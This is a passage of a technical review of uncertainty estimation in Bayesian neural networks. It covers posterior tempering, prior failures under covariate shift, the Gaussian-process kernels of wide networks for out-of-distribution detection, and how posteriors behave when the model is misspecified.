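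At $T = 0.01$ nearly every sampled network gives a prediction close to 50/50, and the standard formula attributes almost all the uncertainty to noise in the data. An alarm set to go off at 0.2 bits of epistemic uncertainty would not go off. Cooling does less harm to a detector that only ranks inputs by their variance, because if every variance shrinks by the same factor, the ranking and the AUROC don't change. But real posteriors are not single Gaussians. As the temperature falls, a real posterior also loses whole regions of networks that fit slightly less well, and those may be the networks that disagree about a house number.

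One result does favour cooling under shift. On the noisy MNIST digits, Izmailov and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by cooling to $T = 0.001$ but not by changing the scale of the prior. They suspect that the same would hold for corrupted CIFAR-10 images but did not test it. Higher accuracy on noisy digits is valuable, but the experiment did not measure whether the model could detect that the digits were noisy.

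Nor can predictive performance tell a user which temperature gives the right amount of epistemic uncertainty, at least when data are plentiful. In the one-weight model with unit noise and a standard Gaussian prior, the tempered posterior has variance $T/(n+1)$, and the variance of a prediction is

$$1 + \frac{T}{n+1}.$$

With 1,000 data points, the predictive variance is 1.001 at $T = 1$ and 1.00001 at $T = 0.01$, a difference too small to detect with any realistic test set. But the standard deviation of the weight differs tenfold, from 0.03 at $T = 1$ to 0.003 at $T = 0.01$. McLatchie and colleagues proved in 2024 that for well-behaved statistical models, temperature barely affects predictions once the sample is moderately large.

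That theory doesn't cover large neural networks, because they often have more weights than examples and the temperature visibly changes their predictions. But they have the same problem on inputs without labels. Tuning the temperature on validation data selects for its effect on familiar inputs. A colder temperature also reduces the disagreement between posterior samples on unfamiliar inputs, where there are no labels to check whether the reduction is justified.

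## What the prior does on inputs unlike the training data

Like temperature, the prior can change the posterior's spread on unfamiliar inputs without visibly changing scores on ordinary test data. Where there are no training examples, the posterior largely stays close to the prior. Two groups studied the consequences in 2021. One explained why near-exact sampling had lost so much accuracy on corrupted images. The other used infinitely wide networks, which allow exact inference, to examine whether uncertainty should grow away from the data.

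### Pixels that are always black

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the lost accuracy to weights that the training data never constrain. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so many pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. In a fully connected network, the weight $w_k$ on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two factors:

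$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; \big[\,p(D \mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})\,\big]\; p(w_k).$$

The posterior of $w_k$ is therefore its prior, however many digits the network was trained on. Each sampled network has a random $w_k$ drawn from that prior. The MAP estimate sets $w_k$ to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual Gaussian.

On ordinary digits the difference is invisible. Suppose, however, that a scanner fault gives 100 of these dead pixels the value 0.5, and that the prior variance of each weight is 0.1. Each hidden unit then receives an extra input of $\sum_k 0.5\,w_k$, which varies across sampled networks with variance

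$$100 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.1 = 2.5 ,$$

a standard deviation of about 1.6. If a ReLU unit's learned input for this digit is −1, the unit should be off, but the extra input switches it on in about 26% of sampled networks. The MAP network multiplies the same pixels by zero and gives the same answer as before.

The size of the effect depends on the prior variance and the corruption. Izmailov and colleagues used a Gaussian prior with variance 0.01 in their main MNIST experiments, which would reduce the 2.5 to 0.25. But one of their corruptions was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, and 100 pixels with that much noise would add a variance of 9 on average.

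Weight decay only partly explains why ordinary training is robust to corrupted inputs. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without it were still fairly robust, because standard methods start the weights close to zero and a weight that receives no gradient stays where it started. Larger initial weights lowered accuracy under most corruptions.

### Linear dependencies in general

Few datasets have pixels that are always black, but the argument extends to any linear combination of inputs that is constant over the training set. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal values. Only the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2$, then affects the training predictions, and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior distribution. If noise gives the pixels the values 0.8 and 0.2, the hidden unit receives

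$$0.8\,w_1 + 0.2\,w_2 = 0.5\,(w_1 + w_2) + 0.3\,(w_1 - w_2).$$

The first term is the input the unit would have received from two pixels of value 0.5. The second term is random, with variance $0.3^2 \times 0.2 = 0.018$ when each weight has a prior variance of 0.1. A hundred such pairs of pixels add 1.8 to the variance of the unit's input.

Izmailov and colleagues prove the general statement for independent Gaussian priors on the first layer's weights and biases. If all training inputs lie on a flat surface, the weights in the direction perpendicular to it keep their prior distribution, and the MAP estimate sets them to zero. Only the Bayesian average's predictions then change when a test input moves off the surface. They checked this on MNIST by projecting sampled first-layer weights onto the principal components of the images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along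 them. Along directions with almost no variation, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly and the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 least variable directions hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the MAP network, while the two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 most variable directions.

Convolutional networks apply the same small filter all over the image, so a dead pixel at the border does not leave a weight unconstrained. Only the dependencies among pixels within a filter-sized patch matter. This explains why corruptions differ so much in their effect. Sampled networks cope well when a digit is moved sideways, because its small patches stay much the same. Pixel noise does more harm because it breaks the dependencies within each patch.

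### How much accuracy is lost

In the earlier sampling study, the Bayesian average of a 20-layer ResNet classified 44% of the most strongly pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 69% for the MAP network, although the Bayesian average had been five points better on clean images. In their own experiments, Izmailov and colleagues used smaller networks and one HMC chain of 100 samples, discarding the first ten. The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST, in percent.

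| Test digits | MAP | Variational inference, independent Gaussians | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Outlines only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

HMC matched the other methods on the original digits but had the lowest accuracy on every corruption except one. Drawing 1,200 samples instead of 100 raised its accuracy only from 22.3% to 23.4% on brightened digits and from 34.8% to 38.0% on striped ones.

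Sampled convolutional networks trained on MNIST were also nearly 20 points less accurate than MAP and deep ensembles on photographs of house numbers. On STL-10, a set of photographs that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, sampled networks beat the MAP network but were still clearly behind the ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues tried Laplace, Student-t and other prior families at several scales, and all of them did badly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. Cooling the posterior helped mainly with noise.

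The same weakness appears without distribution shift when the training set is small, because a few examples leave many directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, the MAP network classified 66.4% of test digits correctly and the sampled networks 53.4%. With 100, accuracy was 74.3% and 65.4% respectively, and with 1,000 both were at about 90%.

### Lower confidence or wrong answers

One could defend the posterior by arguing that a network should be unsure about inputs that lie off the surface containing its training data. If the extra spread in its predictions only lowered its confidence, that would be the warning Bayesian methods are meant to give.

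Izmailov and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression the average prediction always equals the MAP prediction. With a zero-mean prior, 100 dead pixels at 0.5 would add 2.5 to the variance of the prediction and leave its mean unchanged.

A ReLU network loses this property because positive and negative disturbances no longer cancel. For the unit with a learned input of −1, the average output across sampled networks rises from 0 to about 0.25, and the later layers receive signals that no training image produced. Izmailov and colleagues also prove, under some technical conditions, that once a dead pixel's value is large enough, the class a sampled network predicts no longer depends on the rest of the image. In effect, the network's random weights determine the class. If the predictions are spread evenly over ten classes, the average gives each about 10%, which is a good warning but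 is useless for classifying the image. If the later layers of most networks map the extra activity to the same class, the average prediction is confident and wrong.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a small convolutional network with standard priors had better average log-likelihood and calibration error than the MAP network, so some of the spread appeared as lower confidence. Under strong corruption, however, both measures were much worse than a deep ensemble's, and with the strongest impulse noise and pixelation they were worse than even the single MAP network's. For the larger ResNet, the log-likelihood under the strongest corruption was on average slightly worse than MAP's, because the lower confidence did not make up for the wrong answers.

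Izmailov and colleagues also reject the idea that sampled networks should only detect strange inputs and leave other models to classify them. They argue that the corrupted photographs are still easy to recognise, and that a model with good uncertainty estimates should not be very unsure about a slightly noisy photograph of a cat. Their objection is persuasive for noise and blur, but less so for inputs with no right answer, such as a house number shown to an animal classifier, where random votes from the sampled networks would be useful.

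### Why cruder methods do better

Deep ensembles avoid the problem almost entirely because they average the predictions of several MAP solutions, each with near-zero weights in the unconstrained directions. SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights recorded late in training, when weight decay has already shrunk those directions. Monte Carlo dropout only removes parts of a single set of weights that approximates a MAP solution.

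When two pixels are always equal, the exact posterior is narrow along $w_1 + w_2$ and wide along $w_1 - w_2$, but variational inference with independent Gaussians gives a fit that is narrow in both directions. This narrowness makes the method overconfident between clusters of data, but here it protects the method from noise. It doesn't protect against noise in a dead pixel, because a dead pixel leaves individual weights unconstrained by the data, and an independent Gaussian can match the prior on each of them exactly. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would have the same fault as the exact posterior in every direction.

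### A prior fitted to the training inputs

Since the trouble comes from wide priors in directions that the data never use, Izmailov and colleagues proposed narrowing the prior there. Their **EmpCov** prior (for empirical covariance) applies to the first layer:

$$p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; a\,\Sigma_x + \epsilon I\big),$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $a$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a principal component on which the inputs have variance $s^2$, the weights have prior variance $a s^2 + \epsilon$. Along a constant direction they have only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, for example, the 100 dead pixels at 0.5 would add a variance of 0.0025 to a hidden unit instead of 2.5. The construction uses the training inputs but not their labels, so it does not count any label twice.

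With this prior, sampled networks became competitive with deep ensembles for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. The gains were clearest on noise and on images from other sources. For a convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. The prior did little for brightness and fog because these raise the average value of all pixels. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel adds $c$ times the sum of a filter's weights to every output of that filter. With 25 weights of variance 0.01, that sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. The brightness corruption shifts the input by 1.44 standard deviations, so it moves the filter's output by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A further prior that pulls each filter's sum towards zero largely fixed the brightness and fog cases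 but did not help with Gaussian noise.

Each of these priors therefore protects against the kinds of shift its designers anticipated, and the remaining failures involve other kinds. In one experiment, ten pixels added to images of digits revealed the class during training but not at test time. EmpCov lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% and its log-likelihood from −0.598 to −1.146. The added pixels vary a lot across the training set, so the prior allows large weights on them.

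EmpCov can also make epistemic uncertainty too low. Networks drawn from the posterior nearly agree about a digit with a bright border because none of them gives the border much weight. That agreement is appropriate if the border is a scanning fault, but not if it shows that the image came from an entirely different source. Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration, but these measures don't show whether the new prior makes unfamiliar images harder to detect.

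### Exact inference in infinitely wide networks

Whether uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar inputs is easier to study when inference is exact, and a classic result makes that possible. Take a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units, activation function $h$, and independent zero-mean Gaussian priors in which the output weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/H$ and the bias has variance $\sigma_b^2$. Its output is a sum of $H$ independent random contributions, each getting smaller as $H$ grows. By the central limit theorem, the output at any input tends to a Gaussian, and the outputs at any finite set of inputs tend to a joint Gaussian. Such a distribution over functions is a **Gaussian process**. Its covariance function, called the **kernel**, is

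$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(a(x))\,h(a(x'))\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the random input to a hidden unit. Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and two groups extended it to deeper networks in 2018. These results concern the prior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the exact posterior over functions converges as well.

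For regression with noise variance $s^2$, the posterior variance of the function at a new input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,\big[K + s^2 I\big]^{-1} k(X,x),$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs and $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between them. The labels do not appear in this formula. With the noise level fixed, the kernel and the positions of the training inputs determine the epistemic uncertainty completely, so the architecture has decided how uncertainty behaves away from the data before anyone has collected a label.

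### A ReLU kernel and a squared-exponential kernel

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, compared the kernels of common networks with the squared-exponential kernel, a standard choice in Gaussian-process regression:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2 l^2}\right),$$

where the length-scale $l$ sets how quickly the function can change. The prior variance $k(x,x)$ is 1 everywhere, and a training point reduces it only nearby. The posterior variance is then roughly a constant minus an estimate of how densely the training inputs cover the region, which is just what a detector of unfamiliar inputs needs.

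The kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $k_0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x^\top x'/d$ for $d$ inputs, and $\cos\theta = k_0(x,x')/\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}$. It depends on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them instead of their distance, and its prior variance grows with the squared length of the input. The table works through an example with a single input, observations at −2 and 2, noise variance 0.02, and all other variances and the length-scale set to 1.

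| Input | Distance to nearest observation | ReLU, prior variance | ReLU, posterior variance | Squared-exponential, posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (observed) | 0 | 3.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 (middle of the gap) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2 | 9.5 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 8 | 51.5 | 11.2 | 1.00 |

The squared-exponential variance returns to near its prior value of 1 at every point far from an observation. The ReLU variance also rises away from the data, consistent with Foong and colleagues' finding that exact inference in wide ReLU networks is more uncertain in a gap between clusters than at the clusters. But the ReLU variance at 0 is only half that at 4, although both points are equally far from the nearest observation. A detection threshold of 0.5 would flag the input at 4 but miss the one at 0, which lies in the gap.

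D'Angelo and Henning compared the uncertainty from a squared-exponential kernel with that of an infinitely wide ReLU network on two-dimensional data. With 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters, the squared-exponential uncertainty followed the shape of the data closely, but the ReLU network's did not. With points on two concentric rings, the ReLU network was not clearly uncertain in the empty centre or between the rings. Finite-width networks sampled with HMC behaved much like their infinite counterparts, so the behaviour is not specific to infinite width. Treating the two-cluster test as a classification problem gave similar results.

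The outcome depends on the activation function. A network with cosine units has a kernel close to the squared exponential, and its uncertainty was about as good as that kernel's. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose hidden units respond only to inputs near their centres, also did well near the data but became more certain far away. Its prior places the centres around the origin, so far beyond them every unit outputs nearly zero and the sampled networks all output nearly the same value, the bias.

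Uncertainty away from the training data depends on the prior over the weights as well as on the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two Gaussian priors on a one-dimensional problem, one with its variance divided by the network's width and one without. Both posteriors fitted the data well, but their uncertainty between and beyond the data points differed greatly.

*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show that Bayes' rule does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose the model class contains only two functions, which differ at every input, and one of them generates the data. After enough observations, the posterior settles on the right one. Epistemic uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, including at inputs unlike any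 in the training set, even though inference is exact and the model class is correct. The posterior describes how labels depend on inputs, and it contains information about where the inputs came from only if the prior lets functions vary freely away from the data.

### From two dimensions to images

D'Angelo and Henning tested whether practitioners could get higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs by switching to a network whose kernel resembles the squared exponential. They ran exact inference on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 0 against 1, using 1,000 training images and treating the labels as numbers. They then measured whether the posterior standard deviation was higher on the other eight digits and on photographs of clothing.

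| Kernel | Test accuracy (%) | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length-scale 1 | 99.4 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, length-scale 5 | 99.5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, length-scale 10 | 99.4 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9 | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine, weight variance 1 | 98.9 | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Cosine, weight variance 100 | 99.0 | 0.895 | 0.973 |

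The squared-exponential kernel was slightly more accurate but no better at detection, and the ReLU kernel was among the best at recognising clothing. This is because some clothing images are closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits are. A short length-scale therefore gives uncertain predictions for genuine digits, a long one gives confident predictions for some clothing, and no value in between avoids both errors.

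These results count against the squared-exponential kernel as a general remedy. They also weaken the criticism of ReLU networks, whose uncertainty detected clothing images very well. D'Angelo and Henning argue that nobody could have predicted this success from the theory. When they examined two-dimensional slices through the space of images, the inputs with the lowest ReLU uncertainty barely looked like digits, and one clothing image got a lower uncertainty than a real test digit. A high AUROC on one pair of datasets therefore gives limited assurance that the network will detect other kinds of unfamiliar data.

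One proposed complementary test is to draw inputs from the regions where the model is most certain and check whether those inputs resemble the training data. In two dimensions, the kernels that follow the data pass this test. For images, none of the kernels examined had good enough uncertainty to pass.

### Generalising well against flagging novelty

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can conflict with high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. They sampled 35 noisy points from two periods of a sine wave and fitted two Gaussian processes, one with a squared-exponential kernel and one with a periodic kernel, which encodes the correct assumption that the function repeats. The periodic model had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029) and higher evidence, the usual Bayesian measure for choosing between models. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of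 the training points, so that uncertainty could not be used to tell new inputs from familiar ones.

Their general argument uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's expected error on new data. The bound is lower when the model fits the training data and the posterior stays close to the prior, and both are easier with a prior restricted to a few suitable functions. High uncertainty away from the data instead requires a prior rich enough that many functions fit the training points and diverge elsewhere.

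Whether this is a real conflict depends on why the user wants unfamiliar inputs flagged. If the function is periodic, the model's confident predictions outside the training range are correct, and flagging them would waste someone's time. The conflict arises when the prior's assumption fails on inputs the data don't cover, or when the user wants to know about unfamiliar inputs whether or not the prediction is right. A medical program has both problems. For example, a scan from a new machine may break an assumption that held for every earlier scan. EmpCov makes the same tradeoff by assuming that directions absent from the training images carry no information, which improves accuracy under noise.

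The example is a single small regression problem, and the reasoning about the bound does not show how severe the trade-off is for large classifiers. Izmailov and colleagues point out that deep ensembles often improve both accuracy under shift and out-of-distribution detection, which suggests that the two aims are compatible over at least some range.

### Why the data cannot settle it

Gelada and Buckman had made a broader objection in a blog post that followed an argument on Twitter. They agree that epistemic uncertainty would be very valuable, but doubt that Bayesian neural networks supply it. Their case can be put with the ratio form of Bayes' rule. For two functions $f_1$ and $f_2$,

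$$\frac{p(f_1 \mid D)}{p(f_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid f_1)}{p(D \mid f_2)} \times \frac{p(f_1)}{p(f_2)} .$$

Suppose a network $f_1$ classifies new images well, and another network $f_2$ is trained on the same examples plus new images with deliberately wrong labels. Large networks can memorise even random labels, so $f_2$ will fit the original training set as well as $f_1$ does. The two then have equal likelihoods, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. We have reason to trust the posterior's average prediction and its spread only if we have reason to think that a Gaussian prior on each weight gives more probability to functions that generalise.

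Training data cannot separate functions that differ only on inputs from another source, so the prior determines their relative weight in the posterior. Suppose two groups of functions fit a set of animal photographs equally well, but one group labels a certain image of a house number "cat" and the other labels it "dog". If the prior gives the groups equal weight, the posterior gives each label a probability of 50%. If the prior gives 99% of the weight to the "cat" group, the posterior probability of "cat" is 99%. More animal photographs will not change these probabilities unless they fit one group better than the other.

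Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, found reasons to doubt that a larger training set makes the prior irrelevant, even on familiar inputs, when the network grows along with the data. They studied ReLU networks with two layers of weights and replaced the continuous prior on the first layer with a list of 200,000 settings drawn from a Gaussian. For each setting, inference over the last layer is exact linear regression, so the posterior prediction is a weighted sum of 200,000 known Gaussians. When the network had ten inputs, up to 98% of the settings contributed noticeably. When it had more inputs, and about as many training examples as hidden units, often only one setting did.

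Since a random list may miss the best settings, Fisher and Marzouk then constructed settings that all fit the training data equally well but still gave different predictions at new points. The variance of these predictions grew when they increased the number of inputs, hidden units and examples in proportion. Because the settings have identical likelihoods, only the prior determines their relative posterior probabilities. The result depends on a prior that puts all its probability on specially built settings, so it does not show that an ordinary Gaussian prior behaves this way. The test points also came from the same distribution as the training inputs, where the prior's influence is more surprising than it would be on unfamiliar inputs.

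### Does the architecture supply a good prior?

In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, a reply to critics, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that averaging over many solutions, not the prior or Bayes' rule, distinguishes the Bayesian approach. Averaging often helps, as deep ensembles show. But a Bayesian average weights each solution, and the prior sets the relative weights of functions that fit the data equally well.

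Wilson and Izmailov answer that point more directly in their 2020 paper. The important prior is the distribution over functions that the weight prior and the architecture produce together, and it can be informative even when a Gaussian over the weights looks uninformative. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so even with random weights it tends to treat similar images similarly. When they drew such networks from the prior and ran them on MNIST, the outputs for two images of the same digit were more strongly correlated than the outputs for two different digits. The prior therefore favours functions that give the same label to images of the same digit.

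They also show that a Gaussian process can fit randomly labelled images, so this ability is not unique to neural networks. The model evidence falls as more labels are scrambled, which means the prior gives less probability to functions that fit the scrambled labels than to functions that fit the true ones. In Gelada and Buckman's example, this suggests that $f_2$ belongs to a less probable group of functions than $f_1$ does.

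The results on digits are a good reply to the claim that the prior does not favour functions that generalise, but they are much weaker evidence about novel inputs. A prior that correlates the outputs of similar images also carries confidence from training images over to any input the network represents similarly. If a house number shares edges and textures with photographs of trucks, strong correlation makes the sampled networks all classify it as a truck. The kernel experiments show that a prior can rank familiar functions sensibly, as this one does on digits, and still assign too little uncertainty to a region without data.

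### Priors designed over functions

Another option is to accept the objection and change the prior. People often know how smooth a function should be or how far it should vary, and a Gaussian process can express this directly. Tran and colleagues (2022) adjust the prior over a network's weights until the network's functions resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and then sample the posterior with a stochastic-gradient method. They report large and consistent gains in predictive performance over standard priors and several popular approximations, including for convolutional networks.

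Methods that match a network to a Gaussian process need a set of inputs at which to compare the two, and D'Angelo and Henning find that the match holds only there. They illustrate this with the ridgelet prior, a related construction by Matsubara and colleagues. For a tanh network with 3,000 hidden units, functions drawn from the prior closely resembled the target Gaussian process inside the chosen interval but not outside it. To get the right uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, the designer must include them in the comparison set in advance. This is close to training a network on examples of what it should reject, which works without Bayesian inference. Tran and colleagues demonstrate better predictive performance, but this does not remove the difficulty, because performance depends mainly on inputs the designer did anticipate.

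Building the desired behaviour into the architecture avoids the need for a comparison set. *PoRB-Nets*, by Coker, Pradier and Doshi-Velez, places a prior on networks of radial basis functions. The user can set the size of the function's variation separately from its length-scale, which depends on how densely the basis functions cover the input space. Using cosine units is a similar approach. Both approaches suit problems with a few meaningful inputs, such as temperature and pressure, where an engineer can estimate a length-scale. For photographs, a length-scale needs a distance that reflects how images differ in content, and the digit experiments showed that distance between pixel values does not reflect this.

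## Exact posteriors when the model class is wrong

A prior only divides probability among the functions that a model can represent. If the true relation is not one of them, neither a better prior nor a perfect sampler can find it. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how the posterior behaves in that case as data accumulate. Under certain conditions, it concentrates on a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the range of the prior and the true data distribution. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several values if the model is wrong, and the posterior then need not converge to a fixed distribution over them.

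### Concentration on the closest member

The posterior favours the values closest to the truth in KL divergence. Write $p_0(y \mid x)$ for the true distribution of the label and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The closest member of the class has

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x, \theta)}\right],$$

where the expectation runs over inputs and labels from the same source as the training data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that if there is exactly one such value, and the model is smooth with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior approaches a Gaussian:

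$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat\theta,\; \tfrac{1}{n}V^{-1}\right).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ examples, which approaches $\theta^*$, and $V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence at $\theta^*$. The variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, as it would if $\theta^*$ were the truth. No term in the formula depends on how far the closest member is from the truth.

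Even as a statement about $\theta^*$, the Gaussian can have the wrong width. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, but the data have a standard deviation of 3. The 95% posterior interval extends $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ either side of the sample mean. The sample mean varies three times as much as the model assumes, so the interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time. If the data's standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the interval contains the true mean more than 99.9% of the time. The correct covariance is the "sandwich" $V^{-1} S V^{-1}/n$, where $S$ is the covariance of the gradient of one example's log-likelihood. It equals the posterior covariance $V^{-1}/n$ when the model is right, because then $S = V$.

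Variational inference takes less computation than exact inference, but it doesn't avoid the problem. Wang and Blei proved in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that variational posteriors centre on the same parameter value as exact posteriors, the one that brings the model closest to the true data distribution.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

A straight line is simple enough to check this by hand. Let the truth be $y = x^2$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1. The model is $y = a + bx$ with the noise level known and a broad prior on $a$ and $b$. The closest member is the least-squares line, $y = x - 1/6$. For large $n$ the posterior variance of the line's height at $x$ is

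$$\frac{0.1^2}{n}\Big(1 + 12\,\big(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big).$$

With 10,000 points, this gives:

| Input | True value | Prediction | Posterior standard deviation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.83 | 0.009 | 6.17 |

At $x = 3$ the true value is about 700 posterior standard deviations from the prediction. Including the noise of a single observation raises the predictive standard deviation to about 0.1, but the true value is still 61 standard deviations away. With a million points, the prediction stays at 2.83 and the posterior standard deviation falls to 0.0009. The posterior is also too certain inside the training range, though the errors there are small enough that a user might not care.

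The sandwich covariance raises the standard deviation at $x = 3$ from 0.009 to 0.012. This gives an interval of the right width around 2.83, the best line's value there, but the true value is 9. Learning the noise level does not help either. The estimate settles at 0.125 instead of 0.1 because the model can only account for the curvature as noise. Part of the misfit is therefore counted as aleatoric uncertainty, although a curved model would remove it.

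### Whether flexible networks escape

Replacing the line with a neural network would nearly eliminate the error at $x = 0.5$. Universal approximation theorems show that a wide enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Even a modest network trained on 10,000 points would follow the curve almost exactly between 0 and 1.

However, the theorems guarantee only that some width is sufficient, and an engineer has to choose a specific one. Every network in the posterior shares any error that the best network of that size makes, so disagreement among them cannot reveal it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls this shared error the invisible part of epistemic uncertainty.

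The theorems also don't cover inputs outside the bounded region. A ReLU network with one input is a straight line beyond its last bend. If that bend lies just below 1 and the network matches the curve's slope of 2 there, it predicts about 5 at $x = 3$. D'Angelo and Henning count a model class as correct if one of its members matches the truth wherever training inputs can occur, and in their setting the truth isn't defined elsewhere. By that standard, the network is correctly specified even though its prediction at $x = 3$ could be anything, and the prior determines how much the sampled networks disagree there.

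A model with enough capacity to fit the average of $y$ perfectly at every $x$ still has the wrong likelihood if it treats the noise as constant when the noise varies with $x$. Classifiers have less trouble here, because softmax outputs can represent any set of class probabilities. But their likelihood still treats the training examples as independent. If a hospital supplies 100 nearly identical scans from each of 100 patients, the likelihood counts 10,000 observations where there are effectively 100, which makes the posterior standard deviation about ten times too small.

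Finally, the KL divergence is an average over the distribution that generated the training data, and future data may come from a different one. If doctors change the criteria for a diagnosis after the training data were collected, even a network of unlimited capacity will converge on the old criteria, with less and less uncertainty. No choice of architecture can fix this, because the training data contain no trace of the change.

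### Conditions that networks break

The theorem does not strictly apply to neural networks, which could be good news for them. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) lists what Kleijn and van der Vaart assume for independent data: a differentiable log-likelihood that cannot change too abruptly, a second-order expansion of the KL divergence around its minimum, and an invertible curvature matrix. The minimum must also be unique. Networks violate several of these conditions:

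- Swapping hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so the minimum is not unique.
- Rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU unit can do the same. The KL divergence is flat along that curve, so $V$ has no inverse and the limiting Gaussian does not exist.
- Large networks often have more weights than training examples, whereas the theorem fixes the number of parameters while the data grow.

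Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also attribute the theorem's failure to symmetries and redundant weights. Newer versions of the theorem do not cover neural networks either. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, drops the smoothness assumptions but requires the log-likelihood to be concave in the parameters, so the loss must have a single valley, whereas a neural network's loss has many.

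Part of the result can still hold for functions instead of weights. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) studied posterior concentration in infinite-dimensional models, and according to Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, their analysis also covers cases where several members of the model class are closest to the truth. If these members are copies of one function, as with swapped units, the predictions still converge. If they agree on the training inputs but differ elsewhere, the posterior can stay spread out on unfamiliar inputs no matter how much data arrives. This second case is the most hopeful one for Bayesian networks, but the theory does not guarantee it.

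The posterior can also become nearly certain without any basis when two members of the model class are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model class contains only a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, the posterior odds in favor of the first coin after $h$ heads and $t$ tails are $9^{h-t}$. After 10,000 flips, $h$ and $t$ typically differ by around 100, which gives odds of about $10^{95}$ to 1 for one of the coins. With more flips, the lead will eventually change sides, and the posterior will become just as certain of the other coin. Berk described this kind of failure to converge. An even mixture of the two coins would have given the correct 50% probability of heads.

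### Accurate data that spoil the fit

The coin class is bad partly because it isn't convex: a mixture of its members may not be a member. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that nonconvexity can do serious damage in ordinary regression, even when the class contains the true regression function.

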